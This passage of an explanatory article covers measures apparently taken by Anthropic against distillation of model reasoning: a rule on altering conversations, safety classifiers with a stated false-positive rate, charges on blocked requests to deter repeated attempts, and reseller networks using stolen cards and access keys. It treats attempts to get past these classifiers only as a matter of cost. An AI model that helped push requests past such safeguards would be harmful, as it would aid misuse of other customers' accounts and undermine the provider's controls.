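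The rule also affects legitimate software. Programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through may need rewriting. Developers can instead drop the affected reasoning, but the model then continues without it, and Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens they pay for. Some customers will save money, because the service can reuse earlier computation more often when conversations are unchanged. The rule covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

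The classifiers also block some innocent requests. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that applies to each request and errors are independent, a programming session of 50 requests has up to a

$$1 - 0.999^{50} = 4.9\%$$

chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, errors probably cluster on certain kinds of work, such as research on how models reason, so most customers would see none and a few would see many.

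Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, according to Clubic. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive. If a blocked request costs 1 cent, a successful one costs 12 cents, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, each trace costs about $1.11. A thousand traces would then cost about $1,100 and a million about $1.1 million, so the charge discourages large campaigns much more than small ones. But it works only if the distiller pays the bill, and Anthropic reports that the reseller networks often use stolen credit cards and other customers' access keys.

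Anthropic also gives up revenue. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from these networks. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million.
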